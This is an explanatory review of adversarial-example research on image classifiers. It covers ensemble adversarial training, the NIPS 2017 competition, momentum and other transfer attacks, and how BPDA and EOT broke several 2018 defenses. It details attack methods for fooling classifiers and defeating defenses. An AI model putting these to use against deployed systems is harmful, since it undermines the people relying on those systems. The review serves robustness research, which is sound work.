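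They set the random step α to half of ε. With ε = 16 on a 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 100 goes to 92 or 108 at random. If the gradient of the loss at the new point is positive, the attack then adds 8, giving 100 or 116. About half of the pixel values therefore end up where they started, and the other half move by the full ε. On a linear model the attack would be half as effective as FGSM, so it can beat FGSM only where the gradient at the original image poorly predicts how the loss changes around it.

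It beat the plain single step on every ImageNet network tested. These are top-1 error rates (the share of images whose highest-scoring label is wrong) on 10,000 images with ε = 16/256. All three attacks use Step-LL's least-likely label.

| Network | One step | Random start, then one step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
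| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The adversarially trained Inception v3 gets 22.0% of unmodified images wrong, so an error rate of 26.6% under an attack with one gradient step looked like near-complete robustness. Adding a random step before the gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%. Two gradient steps produced a lower error rate than this, so a random first step helped the attacker more than one along the network's own gradient. An attacker without the weights could also do fairly well. The strongest of 20 attacks transferred from other networks produced an error rate of 40.8%.

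The flaw also appeared on MNIST. One small network had an error rate of 4.3% under FGSM and 40.6% under R+FGSM. When Tramèr and colleagues added input dropout, which hides a random part of each image during training, the two error rates became nearly equal, at 11.6% and 11.1%. Input dropout helped their other MNIST networks only slightly. They did not use it on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy there.

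An obvious fix is to train on R+FGSM examples instead. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST and got over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but 18.0% under 20-step PGD. They may have given up on the idea too soon. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter found that training with a very similar attack can match multi-step training, provided the trainer tunes the step sizes and stops early, as Tramèr and colleagues later acknowledged.

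### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

Tramèr and colleagues chose a different repair, which was to compute most of the adversarial examples on networks that training cannot change.

1. Take a few pretrained networks and keep their weights fixed. For the best model, an Inception ResNet v2, these were an Inception v3 and another Inception ResNet v2.
2. For each batch of training images, pick a source at random from the fixed networks and the network in training.
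3. Compute Step-LL examples on that source and use them to replace half of the images in the batch.
4. Update the weights of the network in training to lower its loss on the whole batch.
5. After training, attack the network with adversarial examples computed on held-out networks that played no part in steps 1 to 4. These were an Inception v4 and two ResNets, with 50 and 101 layers.

With two fixed networks, about two thirds of the batches contain adversarial examples from those networks, and the degenerate solution does not lower the loss on those examples. The method also adds little computation per batch, since a trainer can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance. However, Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the data to converge instead of 187.

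Robustness to the fixed networks' examples is useful only if it extends to attacks that the network has not seen. Tramèr and colleagues offer a theorem on this point. Informally, if a network is robust to the attacks used in training, its error under a future attack is bounded, provided that the future attack is not "much stronger" on average. The formal version adapts a known result on models that learn from one kind of data and then face another. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network h of the given type satisfies

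$$\big|\hat{R}(h) - R(h, A^*)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc}(A_{\text{train}}, A^*) + 2R_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

where R̂(h) is the average loss on N adversarial training examples and R(h, A\*) is the expected loss under the future attack A\*. The term R_N measures how easily networks of this type fit noise, and like the last term it shrinks as N grows.

The condition comes from the remaining term, the discrepancy. Suppose there is one training attack, and two networks give the same answer on 90% of its examples but on only 60% of the future attack's examples. The discrepancy is then at least 0.3, because it is the largest such difference over all possible pairs of networks. If there are several training attacks, the discrepancy is the average of their largest differences.

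Nobody can calculate this for an attack that does not exist yet. Large networks are also so flexible that some pair of them will probably behave very differently on two sets of examples that look much alike, which would make the bound too loose to guarantee anything. The theorem states the condition precisely but gives no reason to expect future attacks to meet it. Tramèr and colleagues recognized that they could not guarantee robustness to arbitrary attacks on ImageNet, and they relied on experiments there.

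### Results on ImageNet

They ran five attacks: Step-LL with and without a random start, FGSM, iterative FGSM, and PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. They computed each attack on the three held-out networks separately and on all three together, which makes 20 transfer attacks. The last column gives the highest error rate among the 20, again with ε = 16/256.

| Network and training | Clean images | White-box single step | Worst transfer attack |
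|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
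| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The best ensemble-trained network misclassified 27.0% of images under the worst transfer attack, 6.8 points more than on clean images, compared with a gap of 14.7 points for the same architecture after single-step adversarial training. Adding a third fixed network as a source of adversarial examples made almost no difference to Inception v3 under transfer attacks. It made Inception v3 much weaker against the white-box single-step attack, because the model trained less often on its own adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that the main benefit came from generating adversarial examples independently of the network being trained, and that variety among the source networks mattered less.

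"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" does not claim white-box robustness. It states that the ensemble-trained networks are not robust to iterative white-box attacks or to a random start followed by a single step. It omits their error rates on these attacks but describes them as similar to those of the Inception v3 model adversarially trained with a single-step attack. That model's error rate on the random-start attack was 64.8%.

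Ensemble adversarial training made the gradients more informative. Step-LL reached 13% to 18% of the iterative attack's loss on the ensemble-trained Inception networks, compared with 7% after single-step training. Two gradient steps were again a stronger attack than a random start followed by one gradient step.

A further test is harder to interpret. For each of 500 images, Tramèr and colleagues searched for up to 100 changes, perpendicular to one another, that each caused an error, choosing candidates that aligned well with the gradient. After single-step training, with ε of 10 or more, they found none for about 80% of the images and more than 90 for most of the rest. After ensemble training, they found many for only a small fraction of images, which they interpreted as a sign of robustness. But they attributed the 80% result to misleading gradients, and the search also depends on gradients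 in the ensemble-trained network, so it can miss adversarial examples there too.

Results on MNIST were mixed. With three fixed networks, the highest error under transfer attacks fell for all four architectures, from 29.3% to 14.5% in the best case and by only 0.1 points in the worst. With a single fixed network, the error rose for one architecture, from 32.5% to 38.6%. MNIST is also a poor guide to harder datasets, because rounding its pixels to black or white was enough to keep an ordinary network's error at or below 11.4% under a white-box iterative attack, without any adversarial training.

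Of the 20 attacks in the ImageNet tests, the FGSM ones transferred best. PGD and the other iterative attacks transferred poorly, and attacking all three held-out networks together did not help. The 27.0% figure therefore came from a one-step attack, close to what the network had trained on, and this weakness became important later. The held-out networks were also closely related to the networks used in training. Whether the result would extend to unseen attacks depended largely on why iterative attacks transferred poorly. If this was a general property of such attacks, the network was fairly safe from attackers who lacked its weights and could not query it. If it was a defect of the attacks available in 2017, someone could fix it.

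### The NIPS 2017 competition

A competition held the same year tested the network against attacks designed by other people. Google Brain organized it for NIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Participants submitted attacks, defenses or both as programs. Attackers had to fool classifiers they did not know and could not query. Each attack had 500 seconds per batch of 100 images, and the organizers drew ε for each batch at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. In the final round, they ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished images and tested the defenses on the altered images.

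A defense d was ranked by its average accuracy over all attacks a in the set A:

$$\text{average}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the defense labels the attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise. After the competition, the organizers also computed each defense's accuracy under the attack that hurt it most:

$$\text{worst}(d) = \min_{a \in A}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[d(a(I_k)) = y_k\big]$$

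Tramèr and colleagues' Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the first development round. It scored 95.3% on average, against 89.9% for the runner-up. The organizers had chosen easy images, on which the network's accuracy without any attack was 97.9%. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network's weights, and many teams built on it. In the final round the network served as a baseline, and its score fell sharply.

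| Defense in the final round | Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser before four networks | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding before the ensemble-trained network | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| Random perturbation before the ensemble-trained network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Ensemble-trained network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winner's average happens to equal the earlier score of Tramèr and colleagues' network. The winner's worst-case accuracy of 11.8% barely affects that average. The published scores imply that 145 attacks counted, so a single attack that reduced accuracy from 100% to 11.8% would lower the average by only 0.6 points. Many of the 145 were also weak. Of the 156 attacks submitted, 65 aimed at a particular wrong label, and Kurakin and colleagues call these much weaker than the untargeted ones. Worst-case accuracy is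 the better guide to security because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

The 1.9% score confirms the white-box weakness that Tramèr and colleagues had already reported. It is not evidence against the black-box claim, because attackers had the network's weights by then. The first-round score of 95.3% was a fairer test of that claim, though against early versions of the attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that defenses that incorporated ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case, and contrast the best of these, at 53.6%, with the winner. The comparison is not very convincing. The winning team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), lists four classifiers whose logits the defense averaged, and the names of two suggest that they also used ensemble adversarial training. Each classifier had its own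 denoiser, a network trained to predict the adversarial change and subtract it. The network trained with ensemble adversarial training had, by itself, the lowest worst-case score in the table.

The random perturbation seems a more likely explanation for the 53.6%. Attackers had tuned their examples to the exact published network, and small random changes to the image can make such examples fail. But nobody designed an attack for that combination. Athalye and colleagues designed one for the runner-up's random resizing and padding, and broke that defense the following year.

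### Attacks that transfer better

The Tsinghua University team that won with the denoiser also won both attack tracks, with an iterative attack that transfers. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain why earlier attacks traded off strength against transfer. FGSM relies on a single gradient, so it often fails even on the source network. An iterative attack follows the source network's gradient closely and may produce an input that only that network misclassifies. They describe the first failure as underfitting and the second as overfitting.

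Their remedy is momentum, a standard technique for training networks. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

$$g^{t+1} = \mu\, g^t + \frac{\nabla_x L(h(x^t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(h(x^t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

The division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale, and μ controls how much of the old total remains. In the competition the team used μ = 1 and ten steps of size ε/10. Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 5, then −2, then 4, in arbitrary units. A plain iterative attack moves the value up, down and up. With momentum the totals are 5, 3 and 7, so the value goes up all three times despite the brief reversal, which may be peculiar to the source network.

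On its own, momentum helped against ensemble adversarial training without defeating it. These success rates are for examples computed on an ordinary Inception ResNet v2:

| Attack | Inception v4, undefended | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.1% | 7.5% |
| Iterative, no momentum | 20.8% | 5.8% |
| Iterative with momentum | 62.1% | 15.7% |

Adding momentum roughly tripled the iterative attack's success rate against both networks. The attack then transferred better than one-step attacks, contrary to the pattern that Tramèr and colleagues had relied on. Even so, about 84% of the examples failed against the defended network, and examples made on the other three source networks failed more often.

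Dong and colleagues got further by attacking several source networks at once. They averaged the networks' logits with weights w_k and ran the momentum attack on the result as if it were one network:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_k(x), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Dong and colleagues report that adversarial examples made using momentum and the averaged logits of several networks fool ensemble-trained networks in the black-box setting, and that they were the first to show this. Tramèr and colleagues had also tried using several source networks together and found no benefit. Their attacks did not use momentum, and they followed an earlier method in averaging the networks' predicted probabilities, which Dong and colleagues found less effective than averaging logits.

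The untargeted attack that won the competition used eight source networks, three of which were the published ensemble-trained networks. Its results against those three were therefore white-box, and its results against entries built on them were partly white-box. Testing the black-box claim requires an attacker with access only to other networks.

Researchers soon found more ways to keep an iterative attack from overfitting its source model. Cihang Xie, a member of the runner-up team in the defense track, turned that team's idea into an attack. At each step, the attacker may randomly resize and pad the image before computing the gradient, so the change has to work on many versions of the image. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), by Xie and his colleagues, combined this method with momentum and tested it on the competition's top defenses and baselines.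 The combined attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the winning momentum attack.

Dong and colleagues' translation-invariant attack of 2019 looks for a change that works when the image shifts by a few pixels in any direction. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow. But an image classifier of this kind responds in much the same way to an image and to a slightly shifted copy, so the attacker can compute one gradient and blur it, replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbors:

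$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(h(x^t), y)\big)$$

Here W holds the weights of the blur and the asterisk stands for convolution. The blur removes the gradient's fine detail, which is most likely to depend on the particular source network.

Wu and colleagues (2020) instead changed how the gradient passes through the source network. A residual network, or ResNet, consists of blocks that each add something to their input, so that a block turns z into z + f(z). The plain z reaches the next block through what engineers call a skip connection. When the attacker works backward to find the gradient, each block contributes a factor of 1 + f′(z), in which the 1 comes from the skip connection. Wu and colleagues shrink the other part:

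$$1 + f'(z) \;\longrightarrow\; 1 + \gamma f'(z), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

If f′(z) is 2 and γ is 0.5, the factor drops from 3 to 2, and the skip connection's share rises from a third to a half. The effect compounds over dozens of blocks. Examples computed from such gradients transfer much better, apparently because the skip connections carry information that other networks share.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, this last attack reduced the accuracy of their best network to 22% with ε = 16/255. Their own strongest transfer attack had left accuracy at 73.0% with nearly the same bound, 16/256. The two tests may have used different images, but that could hardly explain a 51-point drop. Tramèr and colleagues add that every network in their ImageNet comparison has an error rate of at least 78% under Wu and colleagues' attacks, and that ensemble adversarial training still makes a network more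 robust to the newer attacks.

All of these attacks work without querying the network. Tramèr and colleagues did not test attackers who can query it, but they explained how one might proceed. If the network returns confidence scores, the attacker can repeatedly make small changes to the input, record how the scores change, and estimate the gradient from the results. The attacker can then use that estimate to run R+FGSM, which the defense does not stop.

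### The revision of 2020

Tramèr and colleagues revised their paper as these results came in, and they corrected their claims more plainly than most other defenders in this literature have. In the 2018 abstract, they wrote that their method yields models with "strong robustness to black-box attacks". In the April 2020 abstract, they changed "strong" to "stronger" and added a sentence acknowledging that more elaborate black-box attacks could reduce the models' accuracy. They also added a section on later work and a note about Wu and colleagues' result under their main table.

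The correction was needed because the later transfer attacks stay within the threat model that the paper had defined. In that model, a black-box attacker who cannot query the target still knows its architecture and training procedure, can draw on the same kind of data, and may run any algorithm on their own networks. Such an attacker can therefore use momentum, blurred gradients and skip connections. As far as anyone has shown, Tramèr and colleagues measured their 20 attacks correctly, but they overstated how far the result would generalize, since most of the 20 transferred badly and the strongest resembled the training attack. Xiao and colleagues (2018) provided some other support at the time when they found that the method held up on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against adversarial examples produced by a generator network, but this too was a particular attack, on smaller images.

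By 2020, other researchers had managed to run multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet and had achieved some robustness even to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that this work superseded their results, and that multi-step training had become the standard approach against black-box attackers too.

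## Nine defenses from one 2018 conference, seven with misleading gradients

ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted 13 papers on defenses against adversarial examples for 2018, and ensemble adversarial training was one of them. Athalye and colleagues attacked the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out ensemble adversarial training because it claimed only black-box robustness, and two other papers because they came with proofs. (That makes 12. The count of 13 comes from the slides of their talk, which do not list the papers.)

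Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues report that they broke six of these completely and one partly, each under the threat model set in the defense's own paper. For randomized defenses, the attacker knew the distribution of the random choices but not the values drawn for a particular image.

The evaluation used PGD for L-infinity bounds and the Carlini-Wagner attack for L2 bounds, with 100 to 10,000 steps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks covered the whole test set, and any wrong label counted as a success. On ImageNet, they covered 1,000 random images, and each image had to receive a randomly chosen wrong label. This is harder than causing any error, because mistaking one breed of dog for another counts only if that breed was the target. Bounds are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is 8/256.

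| Defense | Dataset | Bound | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 50% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | None given | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (L2) | Over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 76.7%, at about 0.016 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (L∞) | 32.8% | 0% |
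| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (L2) | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (L∞) | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (L∞) | 16% | 15% |

The first seven rows are the defenses with obfuscated gradients. Each figure is for the defense alone, although several of the papers also proposed combining their defense with adversarial training.

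### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues sort the seven by what went wrong with the gradient. They call a gradient shattered if some operation in the defense has no derivative, or has one that is numerically unstable or points the wrong way.

Thermometer encoding is a clear case of misleading gradients. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) tried to break the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow, a coauthor, had blamed for adversarial examples. They replaced each pixel value x with a row of l zeros and ones, in which entry k is 1 if x is greater than k/l. With ten levels, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.67 all become 1111110000. Almost any tiny change to the pixel leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no useful gradient to follow.

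The designers knew this and built their own iterative attack, which works on the codes directly. A network with thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against this attack, and one also trained on the attack's examples kept 80%. But in their own tests a black-box attack beat the white-box one, which was a warning sign. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered the second network's accuracy from 80% to 67%.

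Athalye and colleagues get around shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the layers and records each output. The backward pass returns through the layers and multiplies their derivatives together, so a single layer with derivative zero makes the whole gradient zero. BPDA keeps that layer in the forward pass but uses the derivative of a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

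The simplest case is a defense that cleans up the image with some function g before handing it to an ordinary classifier f. Cleaning should change the image very little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is 1. The attacker therefore treats g as if it did nothing, but only in the backward pass:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

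In practice, the attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one.

Suppose g rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth, and the classifier's loss is 3u², where u is the rounded value. The pixel starts at 0.52, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.06.

1. The forward pass rounds 0.52 to 0.5, and the loss is 0.75. The true derivative of the rounding is zero, so plain PGD stops here.
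2. BPDA takes the slope of the loss at the rounded value, 6 × 0.5 = 3, and passes it back as if the rounding had a derivative of 1. The slope is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel by a step of 0.02, to 0.54.
3. That still rounds to 0.5, so the loss has not moved. The slope is 3 again, and the attacker goes on to 0.56.
4. Now the pixel rounds to 0.6, and the loss jumps to 1.08.

BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients, partly because some of its steps achieve nothing by themselves. It also works on a layer without useful gradients in the middle of a network, if the attacker can find a differentiable function with similar outputs.

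Keeping the real layer in the forward pass matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend. The attack by He and colleagues on feature squeezing's color rounding also took its gradients at the unrounded image, and with BPDA it might well have found adversarial examples closer to the original images.

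For thermometer encoding, the stand-in for entry k is

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

For a pixel of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then zeros. Rounding every entry up returns the original code. The paper says to round down, but that would give all zeros, so it must be a mistake. With this stand-in, accuracy fell from 50% to 1% at half the original bound and to 0% at the full bound.

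The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding, so the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that this network had trained against the designers' weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

BPDA also dealt with most of the input transformations that Guo and colleagues proposed for ImageNet. There were five: cropping and rescaling, reducing the color depth, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling them in smoothly, and "quilting", which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The strongest kept more than 60% accuracy in the designers' tests. Treating the transformation as the identity in the backward pass, and averaging over the random choices where there were any, Athalye and colleagues got the label they wanted on every image.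 (Their text gives the root-mean-square change as 0.05 and their table gives 0.005. The smaller figure fits better with their statement that the change was 1% of the image on Guo and colleagues' scale.)

Guo and colleagues had attributed much of the defense's strength to the attacker not knowing its random choices. They responded to the attack by telling Athalye and colleagues that quilting might be stronger against an attacker with incomplete information about the process. That is possible, but it is a weaker claim than white-box robustness.

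Another criticism is that Athalye and colleagues broke the transformations one at a time, although Guo and colleagues had also explored combinations. Athalye and colleagues conceded this in their talk, but replied that several weak defenses do not usually make a strong one unless there is some argument that each covers the others' weaknesses. They cited He and colleagues' three combinations. A better argument is that nothing in BPDA prevents an attacker from passing a gradient back through two transformations in a row.

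The third defense in this group is an odd one to count as broken. Ma and colleagues studied local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, which measures how the distances from an image to its nearest neighbors are spread:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

Here r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest image in a batch of clean images, measured in the representation at some layer of the network. With two neighbors at distances 1 and 2, LID is about 2.9, and at distances 1.8 and 2 it is about 19. Adversarial examples from existing attacks had unusually high LID, so a simple classifier could detect them. Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that penalized high LID, and it never succeeded, even with no limit on how much it could change the image.

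A success rate of zero with no bound on the perturbation is one sign that the attack itself has failed. Athalye and colleagues found that the penalty pulled the image toward its current neighbors, which may not be the ones it should end up near. They dropped the penalty, ignored the detector and generated examples that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. At a bound of 0.015, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of the adversarial images as harmless, compared with 98% of clean ones. Ma and colleagues told them that LID was never intended as a defense, although Ma and colleagues had presented it as a detector that was hard to evade.

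### Random resizing and padding

A randomized defense gives the attacker a different gradient every time. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed one that needs no training. It takes a picture of 299 × 299 pixels, resizes it to a random size r between 299 and 330, and places it at a random position on a black background of 331 × 331. A picture of size r fits in (332 − r)² positions, from 4 for the largest size to 1,089 for the smallest, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position in total.

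On clean images the two extra layers cost little. Of the images that the plain networks all labeled correctly, Inception v3 still got 97.3% right. Xie and colleagues then considered three attackers, who planned for no pattern, for one fixed pattern, or for 21 fixed patterns at once. These are the accuracies with the layers in place, where FGSM has a bound of 10 on the 0–255 scale:

| Attack | Patterns planned for | Inception v3 | Ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 |
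|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 51.8% | 95.2% |
| FGSM | 21 | 32.8% | 87.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 21 | 62.9% | 86.1% |

Xie and colleagues read the table as support for the defense, since accuracy remained high even under what they called a very strong attack. But planning for 21 patterns instead of one cut Inception v3's accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 97.4% to 62.9%, which suggests that planning for more would lower it further. That attack also looks for the smallest change that works, so its examples probably lie just across the boundary between two classes, where a slight shift of the picture is enough to undo them. In another test, enlarging the picture by a single pixel raised accuracy under the attack from 2.6% to 97.8%. One pixel is unlikely to make a network robust,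 so the increase shows that the examples were fragile.

The strongest attack, Xie and colleagues wrote, would consider all the patterns, but they called this "computationally impossible" because it would take extremely long and "may not even converge". This is where their argument fails, because an attacker who wants to beat all 12,528 patterns need not compute all of them. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, estimates the average from a sample. If t is a random transformation from the distribution T, the attacker works on the classifier's average output, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

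$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

At each step the attacker draws k new patterns, computes a gradient through each, and changes the image using the average. Suppose four patterns give gradients of 3, −1, 2 and 4 for one pixel value. The average is 2, so the attacker raises the value, but would have lowered it after drawing only the second pattern. The accuracy of the averaged gradient depends on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker samples. The number of possible patterns, whether a hundred or twelve thousand, hardly affects it.

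Drawing fresh patterns also prevents the overfitting that Athalye and colleagues point out in Xie and colleagues' own test. In that test, Carlini-Wagner examples built for 21 patterns fooled Inception v3 on more than 99% of those patterns but only about 37% of new ones.

With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% and made the classifier give every image the label they had chosen for it. They used a bound of 0.031, which is tighter than the 10/255 (about 0.039) used for the 32.8% result. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong on all ten random draws. An adversarial example that worked on 90% of patterns would pass that test only about a third of the time, so theirs must have worked on nearly all patterns.

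The base model in this attack was Inception v3 with ordinary training. Xie and colleagues' second-placed competition entry instead put the layers in front of Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. Its sizes ran only from 310 to 330, which left 3,794 patterns, each of which could be mirrored. The entry averaged its predictions over 30 patterns per image. Athalye and colleagues report no attack on that combination.

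The version with the ensemble-trained network would probably have failed too. That network does not withstand iterative white-box attacks by itself, so the defense would depend mostly on its random layers, which EOT gets around. Averaging over 30 patterns may even help the attacker, because it brings the defense's output closer to the average that EOT targets. In Xie and colleagues' own test, the Carlini-Wagner attack cut the ensemble-trained network's accuracy to 5.8% on the 21 planned patterns, while accuracy on random ones was 86.1%. The attack overfit to the planned patterns, as it did on Inception v3, but with a wider gap. The conclusion that this version would have failed is an inference from other results, and the 0.0% was measured on Inception v3.

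Xie and colleagues treated an attack that requires a lot of computation as unlikely. Athalye and colleagues disagree. They hold that a threat model should not limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations, and that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not increase robustness. They are right if the claim is about whether adversarial examples exist within a bound. Someone running a service might reasonably care how much computation an attack takes, but then the defender has to state and measure that amount, and a tenfold increase would not be enough to reassure anyone.

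### Stochastic activation pruning and a faulty copy

The other randomized defense acts inside the network. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, started from game theory, where the best strategy against an opponent is often a random one. In each layer, their method (SAP) draws r times from the neurons, with replacement and with probabilities p_j proportional to the size of each neuron's output h_j. It sets the neurons that it never drew to zero and scales up the others to compensate:

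$$\hat{h}_j = \begin{cases} h_j / q_j & \text{if drawn at least once} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad q_j = 1 - (1 - p_j)^r$$

The network then averages its outputs over several such runs. Dhillon and colleagues recommended setting r to m, the number of neurons in the layer.

Athalye and colleagues applied EOT with ten samples per step. They also had to fix a numerical problem, because dividing by a q close to zero made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at a bound of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They noted that the designers had tested SAP with only a single gradient step. The version Dhillon and colleagues posted a month later includes an iterative attack, but it takes only four steps at a bound of 4 on the 0–255 scale.

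SAP kept 76.7% accuracy against examples computed on SAP itself but only 50.8% against examples computed on the same network without SAP. Dhillon and colleagues explained that gradients through SAP are noisy and take a lot of computation. This is correct, so the 76.7% reflects the difficulty of computing the attack. The network without SAP had 31.0% accuracy at that bound, so the defense may have added some robustness against transferred examples, but far less than the 76.7% implied.

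More than two years later, Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explained in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that Athalye and colleagues had attacked the wrong network. Only four of the nine defenses had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, and they rebuilt the rest. Their version of SAP left out the averaging over several runs, which made accuracy on clean images too low, and they had to set r to 2m to match the published 83%. This made the copy much less random than the original. In a layer of 1,000 equally active neurons, r = 1,000 drops about 37% of them, while r = 2,000 drops about 14%.

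The 2018 attack, averaging over 100 runs, failed on a correct version of SAP. Even after more than 10,000 iterations, it produced the chosen label less than half the time at a bound of 0.031. Dhillon and Carlini then looked for signs of gradient masking. Examples computed on the unpruned network produced the chosen label 70% of the time, again better than the white-box attack, which showed that the unpruned network could provide a useful gradient. They switched to BPDA, which drops neurons on the forward pass as SAP does but computes the backward pass as if none had been dropped. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

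So the conclusion about SAP was correct, although the evidence for it was wrong. Carlini took sole responsibility for the error, and he and Dhillon say that the need for a different r should have alerted him. They found the error only because both teams had released their code. They also caution that BPDA follows a gradient known to be incorrect, and that in many cases it works worse than the true gradient unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

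### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Two defenses run a long computation on the image before they classify it. The backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so the product can shrink toward zero or grow extremely large.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, observed that PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, assigns low probability to adversarial images. Their defense replaces each value in the image with the most probable one within a fixed distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each replacement affects the ones after it, so the defense evaluates PixelCNN 3,072 times in sequence. If each step shrank the gradient by a tenth, the whole sequence would multiply it by about 10 to the power −141, and if each step enlarged it by a tenth, by about 10 to the power 127.

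Song and colleagues mainly claimed that their defense raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried. The 46% in the table is for an ordinarily trained classifier. The researchers had dismissed attacks on the whole system because of the computation required and the vanishing gradients.

PixelDefend's purified image is close to the original by design, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to treat all 3,072 steps as the identity in the backward pass, which made the length of the computation irrelevant. The attack reduced accuracy to 9% for a classifier that gets 95% of clean images right. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make that classifier more robust.

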